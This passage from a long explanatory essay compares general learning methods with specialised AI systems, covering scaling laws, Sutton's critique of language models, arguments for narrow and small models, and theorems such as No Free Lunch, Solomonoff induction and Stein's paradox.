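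Cannell thought deep learning had already shown that the ideal amount of prior knowledge is "just a little". By 2015 networks with fairly simple architectures were leading in image and speech recognition and learning to play Atari video games. In his account, the same universal learner becomes a visual system when trained on images and a speech recogniser when trained on speech. He described the brain in the same way, citing experiments in which brain tissue processed unfamiliar kinds of input, and concluded that brains and deep networks are the same kind of machine.

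If Cannell is right, Hawkins's contrast between brain-inspired AI and deep learning matters much less. Reference frames and cortical columns become one choice of prior and learning procedure among many. They could still be a very good choice, perhaps needing a thousandth of the data, but Hawkins could no longer say that only his design is universal. Cannell also credits Hawkins's *On Intelligence* with spreading the idea of a single cortical algorithm among AI researchers, which he thinks helped prepare the way for deep learning.

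The essay's first critic objected that "deep learning" is a vague name for many architectures, each with settings that people adapt to the task, and that finding good settings is itself a difficult learning problem. The critic also took people's quick learning as a sign that they have stronger priors. Cannell's answer dealt mainly with the brain. He agreed that backpropagation, which deep networks use to calculate how each weight affects the error, is not biologically plausible, and suggested that the brain might use a related method. The brain and deep networks could therefore be broadly the same kind of machine and still differ in how they learn.

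Another difficulty is that his definition requires a universal learning machine to keep improving itself as it acts, which a released language model normally does not do. The training process fits the definition better than the finished model does. The evidence available in 2015 also came mostly from separate networks, each trained for one kind of task, so it supported a broad learning algorithm but not yet a broad trained system.

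### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of data used to train it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the results with

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

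where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The constant 1.69 estimates the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

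The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which means a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. Making both the network and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computation, lowers the loss to about 1.81 and raises the probability to 16%. No further increase could raise the probability past 18%. The hundredfold increase in computation removes about half of the error that scaling can remove. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, later found problems with the fit and published different constants, but kept the form of the equation.

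These small changes in loss matter because a model has to learn a great deal to achieve them. A model can better predict the last line of a proof if it can follow the argument, or the name of a murderer if it can follow the plot. Scaling laws also let developers estimate the return on a large training run before paying for it. Similar curves for other kinds of data support the case for a universal method. In 2020 Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found them for images, video and mathematical problems, with different constants for each. Earlier that year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found that the total size of a transformer language model mattered much more than the exact number and width of its layers. This is what one would expect of a general method if Sutton is right.

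But a scaling law predicts only the loss on data like the training data, not which skills a model will gain or how well it will handle something unfamiliar. Reaching the predicted loss also requires that enough training data exist, and the larger model in the example would need 14 trillion tokens.

### One network for text, images, code and robots

Transformers spread across domains because engineers found ways to turn very different material into sequences. A transformer processes lists of numbers, and the same architecture works whether each list represents part of a word or part of a picture. Code was the easiest case, since it is already text. In 2021 OpenAI made Codex, a programming model, by training a GPT language model further on public code. A Vision Transformer can cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a sequence of 196 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels.

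To build RT-2, a system for controlling robots, Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots at work. They divided the range of each arm movement into 256 steps, so that a command became a short string of whole numbers, which the model produced in the same way as words. When asked for something that could serve as an improvised hammer, the robot picked up a rock, although it had not learned about hammers from the robot recordings.

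People had to design the encoding of arm commands, but the architecture, the learning rule and the next-token prediction task did not change. That comes close to learning a new domain without redesigning the procedure. However, Brohan and colleagues found that web knowledge helped RT-2 choose objects and interpret instructions but did not give it new physical movements, which it could learn only from robot data.

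### Sutton against language models

Sutton accepts that language models scale with computation "up to the limits of the Internet". But he told Patel that they are also a way of building in large amounts of human knowledge, and that this "feels good" because adding more of it makes them better. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of his lesson. The growth of language models will stall unless they can get more data than people have written down.

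*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and on AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo without using any human games. Silver and Sutton grant that human data gave language models a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning never achieved. But they argue that most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system has been used or soon will be, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries that no person has made.

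Their proposed agents would learn over months or years from a continuous stream of events, with rewards based on the measured consequences of what they do. At present, a human expert often rates an AI system's health advice before anyone has followed it. One of the proposed agents could instead learn from the user's later heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would set a goal such as getting fitter, and a second network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward, adjusting the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. The agent would also learn a world model to predict the effects of its advice before giving it.

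Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program to identify which attempts worked. This shows how far experience can extend human data, but it is weaker evidence that AI can do without such data, because AlphaProof also used a pre-trained language model. In their other recent example, the Chinese company DeepSeek likewise applied reinforcement learning to a model that had first learned from human text.

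This is also Patel's main reply. He agrees that most future learning will come from experience, but he thinks language models are the natural starting point because they get some answers right from the beginning. Suppose a task requires twenty correct choices in a row, each from ten options, and the reward comes only at the end. A learner that chooses at random will succeed on average once in 10^20 attempts, while one that has learned from human examples to choose correctly nine times in ten will succeed about 12% of the time and can learn from those successes.

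Sutton's usual answer to the problem of distant rewards is a value function. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimate of winning rises, and that rise serves as an immediate reward for the capture. This works well once the learner has reached some rewards and can tell which positions lead to them, but it does not by itself explain how the learner reaches the first one. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but says that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculates that this is because researchers become attached to that approach.

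Sutton's deeper objection to language models as a foundation is that predicting text gives them no goal. Predicting the next token correctly does not change the world, so in his view nothing makes one response better than another. Patel pointed out that developers had since trained models to solve olympiad problems, which is a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

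Sutton is also harsher about deep learning than most of its critics. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well", he told Patel. When a network does generalise, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. This is close to Brooks's 2019 argument, and it is a serious objection to calling deep learning universal, because it means people still supply part of the learning. Patel answered that language models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad problems. Sutton doubted that this showed good generalisation, since nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the models were trained on, and a problem with only one solution does not test whether a learner prefers good solutions to bad ones.

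Reinforcement learning has its own difficulty with breadth. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, was a general framework, but its developers trained a separate specialist for each game. Sutton said that they had not been trying to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea itself is completely general. His answer defends the generality of the learning algorithm, but it leaves open whether experience alone can produce a trained system as broad as a language model.

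In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He also compared human data to fossil fuels, which are finite but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

Sutton has since moved further from the mainstream. In their 2025 paper, he and Silver judged existing technology a good enough foundation, given suitable algorithms. In July 2026 he founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. By then he was calling deep learning "weak and inefficient" and saying it needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The company hopes eventually to build an agent with a trillion parameters, or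 weights, that runs on 20 watts and keeps learning and planning while it works. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

The company's reasoning starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it roughly and must keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. They reject synthetic data (training examples produced by a program) as a solution to the shortage of human text, because people still have to decide which examples are good. Their interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct those simulators, and said that agents should learn their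 own simulators.

The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the problem Hawkins also complained of. Developers can reduce it by collecting data from many users and updating the model in large batches, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do, but a single user does not generate enough data for that. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size (the η in the update rule) and have the network learn those sizes, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. He would also use continual backpropagation, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It works like ordinary backpropagation but keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it had at the start of training. With both changes, the system would still be a layered network that learns by adjusting its weights to reduce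 error, so if they succeed, they will repair deep learning rather than replace it. Javed thinks developers would have to train new models from scratch to benefit, because a network has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else.

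## The case for specialised systems

A company could use the most general learning method available to build only narrow systems. Several groups of researchers favour this approach, for different reasons. Some expect narrow systems to perform better, some think they are easier to secure and hold to account, and others expect a collection of them to cost less than one system that does everything. A flaw in one argument need not weaken the others. For example, a narrow model could be less accurate than a general one and still be the better choice because auditors can test it properly.

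### Focus and performance

Goldfeder and colleagues, a group that includes LeCun, first dispute the idea that humans are general. They think people believe it because people cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. Programmers can now write software that beats him without much difficulty, so the group says he is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is much harder to program than chess even though people find it easier. They argue that walking feels simple because human survival depended on it.

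These examples show that human abilities have limits, which Hassabis does not deny, but they are weaker evidence that humans are specialists. Carlsen learned to talk, read and play chess with the same brain, while a chess program cannot learn to read.

Any system has finite computation, data and energy, so the argument from limited resources does not depend on any claim about people. If a system spreads these resources over more and more tasks, the share for each task shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do those better. The argument also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem and to biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for one of them. A related argument is that planning becomes intractable in the worst case. A planner that tracks 30 independent yes-or-no facts faces 2^30 possible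 situations, about a billion, and each further fact doubles the number. A planner for a single warehouse can ignore most facts about the world, so it avoids much of this growth.

The resource argument works if the budget is fixed and the tasks compete for it, but neither is always true. Developers can give a general system a much larger budget because they can spread the cost over many uses. If a general model uses 200 times as much computation as a specialist and devotes only 1% of it to the specialist's task, that task still gets twice as much computation as it does in the specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, though they warn of negative transfer when tasks compete.

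Their prediction is also hard to test. They expect that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts, as mixture-of-experts models do by sending each input to a subset of their weights. Because of this exception, a general model that beat every specialist could still count as evidence for specialisation. The claim would then be about how a system is organised internally, and would be of little help to a customer choosing between one general model and fifty specialised ones.

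Their distinction between domain knowledge and domain specialisation is more useful. Growing computation can replace the knowledge, but someone still has to decide what to use the computation for. A developer who knows nothing about proteins must still choose whether to spend the next million dollars on proteins or on something else. But once a protein predictor has learned most of what it can from the known structures, data from chemistry or genetics may improve it more than more protein data would. The argument is therefore stronger for aiming a system at one task than for training it only on that task's data.

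### Fast adaptation and the universal learner

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would be endless. Their goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence also includes useful tasks that humans cannot do. A system that could learn all these skills and tasks would be hard to distinguish from a universal algorithm that produces specialists.

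They could answer that they promise only to handle useful tasks, which excludes nearly all the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure. That distinguishes their goal from universal intelligence, but not from a universal learning algorithm. A better answer is that adaptation may not come from a single learner. They describe the brain as a system of systems and infer that no single system will adapt as people do. They expect to need a hierarchy of different models, including world models for planning. They prefer models that predict a compact summary of future events over models that predict every pixel or word, but their definition does not require any particular architecture.

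If they are right, general ability will come from an organised collection of learners rather than a single algorithm. The inference from the brain is weak, however, because parts of a brain can do different jobs and still share a learning rule, as Hawkins believes they do. The authors also recommend self-supervised learning because, they say, it works on any data whose structure a learner can exploit, which comes close to describing a universal learning algorithm.

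Measuring speed of adaptation also brings back some of the difficulty they hoped to avoid. An evaluator has to choose which tasks to time, how well a system must perform before timing ends, and what it may know beforehand. A model already trained on chess books will learn a variant of chess sooner than one that has not been. They leave it to others to define which tasks are useful, so someone still has to list them.

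Part of their case against relying on one architecture is mathematical. A language model produces text one token at a time. LeCun has argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, this is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but developers now train models to check their work and correct mistakes. The formula would also apply to a narrow language model, so it is an argument for a different architecture, not for specialisation.

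### Security and accountability

A narrow system may be worth having even if it performs no better than a general one. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that algorithms and organisations should specialise because this makes them easier to specify, check and defend. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to perform many tasks. On this definition, a recommendation system with trillions of weights is specialised if all it does is recommend. They admit that the definition is not fully rigorous. A language model, for example, is hard to classify because a programmer may call it through a single function, which continues a piece of text, but can use that text to request almost any task.

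Their most technical argument is that large general models are harder to defend. Developers can protect the people in their training data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to every weight update so that an observer cannot tell whether the data included a particular person. If the noise on each weight stays the same, its total size grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights gets 10 times as much noise. Size also makes it harder to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. Defenders look for updates that lie unusually far from the average. In a model with many weights, small differences add up, so normal updates also lie far from the average and a malicious one may not stand out.

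General models also need varied data, usually from the web, which makes private or malicious material harder to find. Accepting longer inputs gives attackers more room to jailbreak a model, which means writing instructions that get round its restrictions.

In practice, size has mattered less for privacy than the geometry suggests. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Xuechen Li and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models with this kind of noise and found that it did not tend to harm the performance of larger models more. The noise protects only the fine-tuning data, not private information that a model learned earlier from the web. Size is also separate from generality, since a narrow recommendation system can be enormous and would then have the same weaknesses as other large models.

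The argument from engineering is stronger. Engineers manage complicated systems by dividing them into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test, replace or mathematically verify one module without understanding the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, cryptographers could study it thoroughly, and most modern software systems depend on it. A defined job also lets engineers work out which permissions a module needs. A model that sorts invoices, for example, does not need access to the internet or a camera. If an attacker takes it over, the damage should stay small, provided the rest of the system checks its output.

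A company can restrict a general model's permissions in the same way, but it cannot define the model's job as precisely. A tester can estimate an invoice sorter's error rate from a representative sample of invoices, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask a chatbot. The authors complain that the European Union's AI Act nevertheless restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye.

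Advocates of specialised systems also borrow from economics. Adam Smith described a pin factory that divided the work into eighteen operations and produced far more than craftsmen who made whole pins. David Ricardo showed that a country can gain by specialising and trading even if its partner is better at producing everything. Similarly, a large model may be better than a small one at both drafting contracts and sorting email, but if its time is scarce, sorting email takes time away from drafting contracts. The small model is then worth using for email. This reasoning has less force when the owner can cheaply run more copies of the large model.

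Their fourth argument comes from sociology. Émile Durkheim thought the division of labour held industrial societies together, and he wanted professional bodies to help settle conflicts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that organisations doing similar specialised work can agree on common standards, as software developers have done for the web. They contrast this with company towns, where one firm employed the residents and ran their housing, shops and schools. They think such firms failed partly because no organisation can play so many roles well. The comparison supports limiting the power of AI companies more directly than limiting what one model should do, because a company could own thousands of narrow models and still dominate its customers' lives.

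The authors consider several objections to specialisation. Narrow, repetitive jobs harm people's health and motivation, but the authors see no reason to think algorithms suffer similarly. Firms can save money by owning their whole supply chain, and connected products can make one another more valuable, as when Facebook bought Instagram. The authors reply that such combinations concentrate market power and spread failures. For example, the foreign attackers who broke into Microsoft's online email service in 2023 may have endangered all its customers, not just the American institutions they had targeted. Another objection, based on Stein's paradox, is that pooling data from several problems can reduce the total error. The authors answer that pooling may take much more computation and that some of the data may be private or poisoned. This only partly answers the objection, since a developer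 with clean data and enough computation could still gain from pooling.

They acknowledge that an overly specialised tool may fail when its setting changes. Some narrow tasks are also hard to specify. Translation is a single job, but nobody can write down everything that makes a translation good, and people disagree about which posts a content moderator should remove. For such tasks, the authors propose specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution does for laws. One project, WeBuildAI, let donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity itself decide together where donated food should go. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but people could govern a general model in the same way.

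### General ability from many services

A collection of narrow systems will eventually face a request that none of them can meet. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a solution he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and that AI systems could provide this ability as another service.

Suppose a farmer wants a program that identifies plant diseases from photographs. One service discusses the request with the farmer. Others design the program, train it, look for ways to make it fail and monitor it after release. The finished program can identify plant diseases but cannot build anything. If the farmer later wants a program to schedule irrigation, the same services can develop that too, so the collection as a whole is general even though no single part needs to be.

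Drexler reaches this design by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans the two abilities are linked, but AI developers routinely separate them. Drexler grants that a fully general learning algorithm could learn any particular skill, but argues that limits on time, information and resources would prevent any single system from mastering every skill. He answers the question about a universal algorithm that produces specialists more clearly than Goldfeder and colleagues do. He can accept that description because he places the generality in the development process.

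A narrow service may still need broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which only turns one text into another but could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering.

He also prefers central development to having each machine learn for itself. In one hour, 10,000 self-driving cars can record 10,000 hours of driving. Their developers can use these recordings to train an improved version, test it before release and share the cost among all the cars. Sutton and Hawkins want machines that keep learning as they work. Such machines would adapt better to local conditions but would be harder to test, because they would keep changing after the test.

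Drexler does not claim that his model removes the dangers of AI. People could use the services to build risky autonomous agents, commit crimes or design more addictive products. Interacting services might also begin to behave like a single agent that nobody intended to build.

Critics have objected that developing so many specialised systems would be expensive. Drexler replied that developers already build broad systems by combining narrower components, and that AI would automate more of the work. Language models then made much of that work unnecessary, because developers can instruct or fine-tune one model to do many different jobs. Drexler has since acknowledged that this weakens his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build. His account still describes fairly well how companies offer AI to customers, but he expected the systems themselves to be more specialised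 than they are.

### Small models inside agents

The economic argument has returned in the design of agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and operate other software. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, observe that an agent mostly uses its model for a few repetitive jobs, such as choosing a tool or filling in a fixed format. They propose using models with fewer than about 10 billion weights, which can run on an ordinary consumer device, for these jobs and keeping large models for open conversation and harder reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends small models by default and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

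According to Belcak and colleagues, running a model with 7 billion weights takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy or arithmetic needed for one with 70 to 175 billion. They did the work at NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and the software for running models on them, so the figure is not independent. But a rough calculation supports it. A standard language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 10 times as many operations as one with 7 billion, and a model with 175 billion needs 25 times as many. The gap would be smaller for large models that use only some of their weights for each token.

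The team also estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agent frameworks. The estimate is based on judging which calls look simple enough, not on replacing the models and measuring the results. If every call cost the same and small models cost a twentieth as much, the bill would fall by 38% to 67%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the calls left for the large model would tend to be the longest and hardest.

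Small models can also produce better results than large ones. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper whose authors have an interest in small models, cites a model with 8 billion weights trained to choose among more than 10,000 tools. That model beat one with 402 billion weights on ToolBench, a test built from over 16,000 real software interfaces.

To convert an existing agent to small models, Belcak and colleagues suggest recording its calls to the large model, removing private information and grouping similar requests. For each group, a developer then fine-tunes a small model on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which takes a few hours of computing on graphics processors. The small model often learns from the large model's answers, so a company that wanted only specialised models would still need someone to train a general one first.

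One objection to using small models is that a larger model of the same generation should understand any language task better, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling laws leave out the benefit of fine-tuning on a particular task. A small model can also make many attempts with the compute a large model uses for one, although this helps only if the agent can tell which attempt is right. They add that agents break problems into pieces too simple to need broad understanding. But dividing the problem correctly may be the hardest part.

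The objection that specialised models may not save money is more serious. Belcak and colleagues call small models "necessarily more economical" for most uses in agents, but they concede that the savings depend heavily on the case and that "the jury is still out" on whether large shared models will be cheaper. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per token at full load but is in use only 5% of the time, its tokens cost as much as those from a large model in constant use. Belcak and colleagues expect better scheduling and falling set-up costs to reduce this problem.

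Each specialised model also needs its own training data, tests and updates. When a supplier changes the format of an order form, the owner of a specialised model may have to collect new examples and retrain it, whereas a general model may need only a new instruction. A general model is also more likely to cope with an unforeseen request, such as a customer asking to cancel half an order and send the rest to a hospital. An agent can pass such requests to a large model, but only if it recognises them as unusual.

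Small differences in reliability become large over a long task. A small model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete about 67% of 20-step tasks without an error, while a large model that is right 99.5% of the time will complete about 90%. If an employee has to spend ten minutes repairing each failure, the wages could easily exceed what the small model saves on computation. Fine-tuning may make the small model more reliable than the large one on routine steps, so a company has to count failures on its own tasks to know which model is cheaper.

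## What theorems about learning do and do not rule out

Some researchers think mathematics has already settled whether one method could work for every task. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions of AI that claim true generality fail because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Other results seem to favour generality. Solomonoff induction is a single method of prediction that works for any computable source of data, and Stein's paradox shows that estimating unrelated quantities together can reduce the total error. The mathematics is sound in each case, but people disagree about what it implies for learners that run on real computers and work on real problems.

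### No Free Lunch with eight functions

David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for search in 1997. Anyone can check a small case of the learning version by hand. Suppose three mushrooms, A, B and C, are each either safe (1) or poisonous (0). A function here is one way of labelling all three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

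Suppose a learner sees whether A and B are safe or poisonous and must predict the label of C. There are eight functions that assign these labels to the three items, and exactly two of them fit any pair of labels the learner sees. If A and B are both safe, for example, C is safe under one of these two functions and poisonous under the other. If all eight functions are equally likely, every learner gets C right half the time, no matter how it uses the first two labels.

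The table compares two learners. When A and B have the same label, the "copier" predicts the same label for C, and the "contrarian" predicts the opposite label. When A and B have different labels, both predict 0 for C.

| Labels of A, B, C | Copier | Contrarian | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 3/12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
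| 0, 1, 0 | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 3/12 |

With equal weights, each learner is right for four of the eight functions, or 50%. The unequal weights make it more likely that all three mushrooms are alike, so the copier scores 3/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 3/12, or 67%, and the contrarian scores 33%. If the mushrooms were never all alike and the other six functions were equally likely, the contrarian would score 67% and the copier 33%.

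Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a learner does well when its biases match the probabilities of the problems it meets. He weighted all problems equally as a tool for proving this and does not claim that real problems are equally likely. But he also warns that pointing out their unequal probabilities is not enough to justify using a particular learner. That requires an argument that the actual probabilities favour it.

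Wolpert's main example shows how broad such an assumption can be. In cross-validation, a scientist holds back some of the data, trains several candidate methods on the rest and picks the one that best predicts the part held back. Averaged over all possible functions, a scientist who picks the worst method instead predicts new cases just as well. Hardly anyone would pick the worst, so researchers evidently share an assumption about the world, although Wolpert says no one has stated it formally. They rely on it in chemistry, linguistics and medicine. Learning therefore needs assumptions, but the theorem does not show that each task needs its own.

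### One assumption for every computable source

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a learner with an extremely broad assumption, that short programs are more likely than long ones to have produced the data. It gives every possible program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output disagrees with the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A 20-bit program that prints "01" for ever has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program that prints the same ten digits and then only ones. The learner therefore strongly favours 0 as the next digit.

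Its guarantee covers any source of data that a program could simulate, including sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true source, and let K(μ), its complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff's learner gives any sequence x a probability M(x) that satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x)

because the true source is among the possibilities and has at least that weight. Taking logarithms turns this into

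−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the learner's total loss, the same kind of loss that developers use to train language models. However long the sequence, the learner loses at most K(μ) bits more than someone who knew the source from the start. This implies Solomonoff's bound on the errors, where the error at each step is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next digit is 1. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ), plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Ignoring that constant, the sum is at most about 347 for a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits. The learner should therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average, even if the sequence never ends.

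A general algorithm needs very little extra data here. A specialised algorithm with the 1,000-bit source built in would save 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly. To weight the programs exactly, the learner would have to know which ones eventually produce the observed data, and some programs run for ever without doing so. Turing proved that no general procedure can always tell whether a program will stop, and the exact weights cannot be computed for similar reasons. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but the learner still can't tell how large the remaining error is. Even trying every 100-bit program once would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion programs a second.

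Wolpert objects to claims that this kind of theory refutes No Free Lunch, because the theory assumes a particular set of weights. He is right, and the two results are consistent. A million labels chosen by coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself, so K(μ) for that list is about a million. The bound then allows a total squared error of about 347,000, while guessing 50% every time would produce only 250,000, so Solomonoff's guarantee is no better than guessing for patternless data. But the assumption is not specific to any task, and the same learner would work for mushrooms, planets and verbs.

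Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, asked in 2006 whether a computable method could be both this powerful and this simple. He showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, such as the one in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse the output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Such predictors exist for every n, but Legg also showed that for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a value of n beyond which no one can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor can learn all these sequences.

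Legg's theorem rules out a simple learner that can predict every sequence up to a high complexity. Cannell and Hawkins, who both expect a universal learner to start from something simple, need much less than that. If the code for a learner takes up a megabyte, the learner will fail on some sequence with a complexity of about eight million bits. But that sequence is constructed to make that one learner fail, and there is little reason to expect it in nature. A short learner can also master sequences more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition can predict an endlessly repeating block of ten million random digits after seeing the block once or twice. The program gets the extra complexity from the data, much as a neural network does in training.

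### Do neural networks make the right broad assumption?

A preference for simple explanations helps only if real problems have them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems usually do, and that neural networks already share this preference. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. There are few short programs, so very few data sets can be produced by one. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If every data set gets equal weight, almost all the weight therefore falls on noise.

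Goldblum and colleagues proved their own version of No Free Lunch from this fact. When labels are random, a classifier can beat guessing only by storing some of them, which takes bits. If there are a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can almost certainly reduce the loss by no more than about 1%. They also used trained networks to compress the real labels of image collections and tables of data, and counted the size of the compressed network as part of the result. For most of the tables, the total was still well below the size of the raw labels, which is very unlikely with random labels.

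They then tested a convolutional network on problems it was not designed for, using tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. The network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is wrong for these pictures, but it still performed well. A mathematical limit on its error, calculated only from how well it fitted the training data and how far it could be compressed, came close to the error they measured.

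Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i with i counting up from 0, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller ones did. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from human text, so the team also tested an untrained version of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights. It still produced repetitive strings of ten binary digits far more often than coin tosses would.

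This is good evidence that a bias can be useful well outside the domain it was designed for. It does not show that a general bias is the best one for each domain, since the image network did not have to beat methods built for tables. Repetition in ten digits is also a very basic kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does limited computation for each input, so it cannot run many of the short algorithms that would generalise well. Some patterns that a programmer would find simple are therefore hard for today's networks.

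They also challenge the idea that people must choose an architecture for each problem. Suppose a program trains 100 million models and picks the best by cross-validation on 20,000 examples. With 99% probability, the winner's error on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so choosing among a huge number of models takes surprisingly little data. If this whole procedure counts as one learning algorithm, then the algorithm can change the architecture for each task without engineers redesigning it. The team calls the procedure impractical because of the cost of training all the models.

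An experiment that needed less computation combined only two networks. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, did better than a Vision Transformer on small data sets but worse on a large one. A weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, performed well on data sets of both sizes.

### Stein's paradox

Combining problems can help even when they have nothing in common. The statistician Charles Stein discovered this in the 1950s, and he and Willard James published a formula for it in 1961. Suppose someone takes one noisy measurement of each of k unrelated quantities, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, xᵢ. The James-Stein estimate is

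(1 − (k − 2)/S) × xᵢ, where S = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₖ².

This moves every estimate towards zero by the same proportion. If k is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than for the plain measurements, whatever the true values are.

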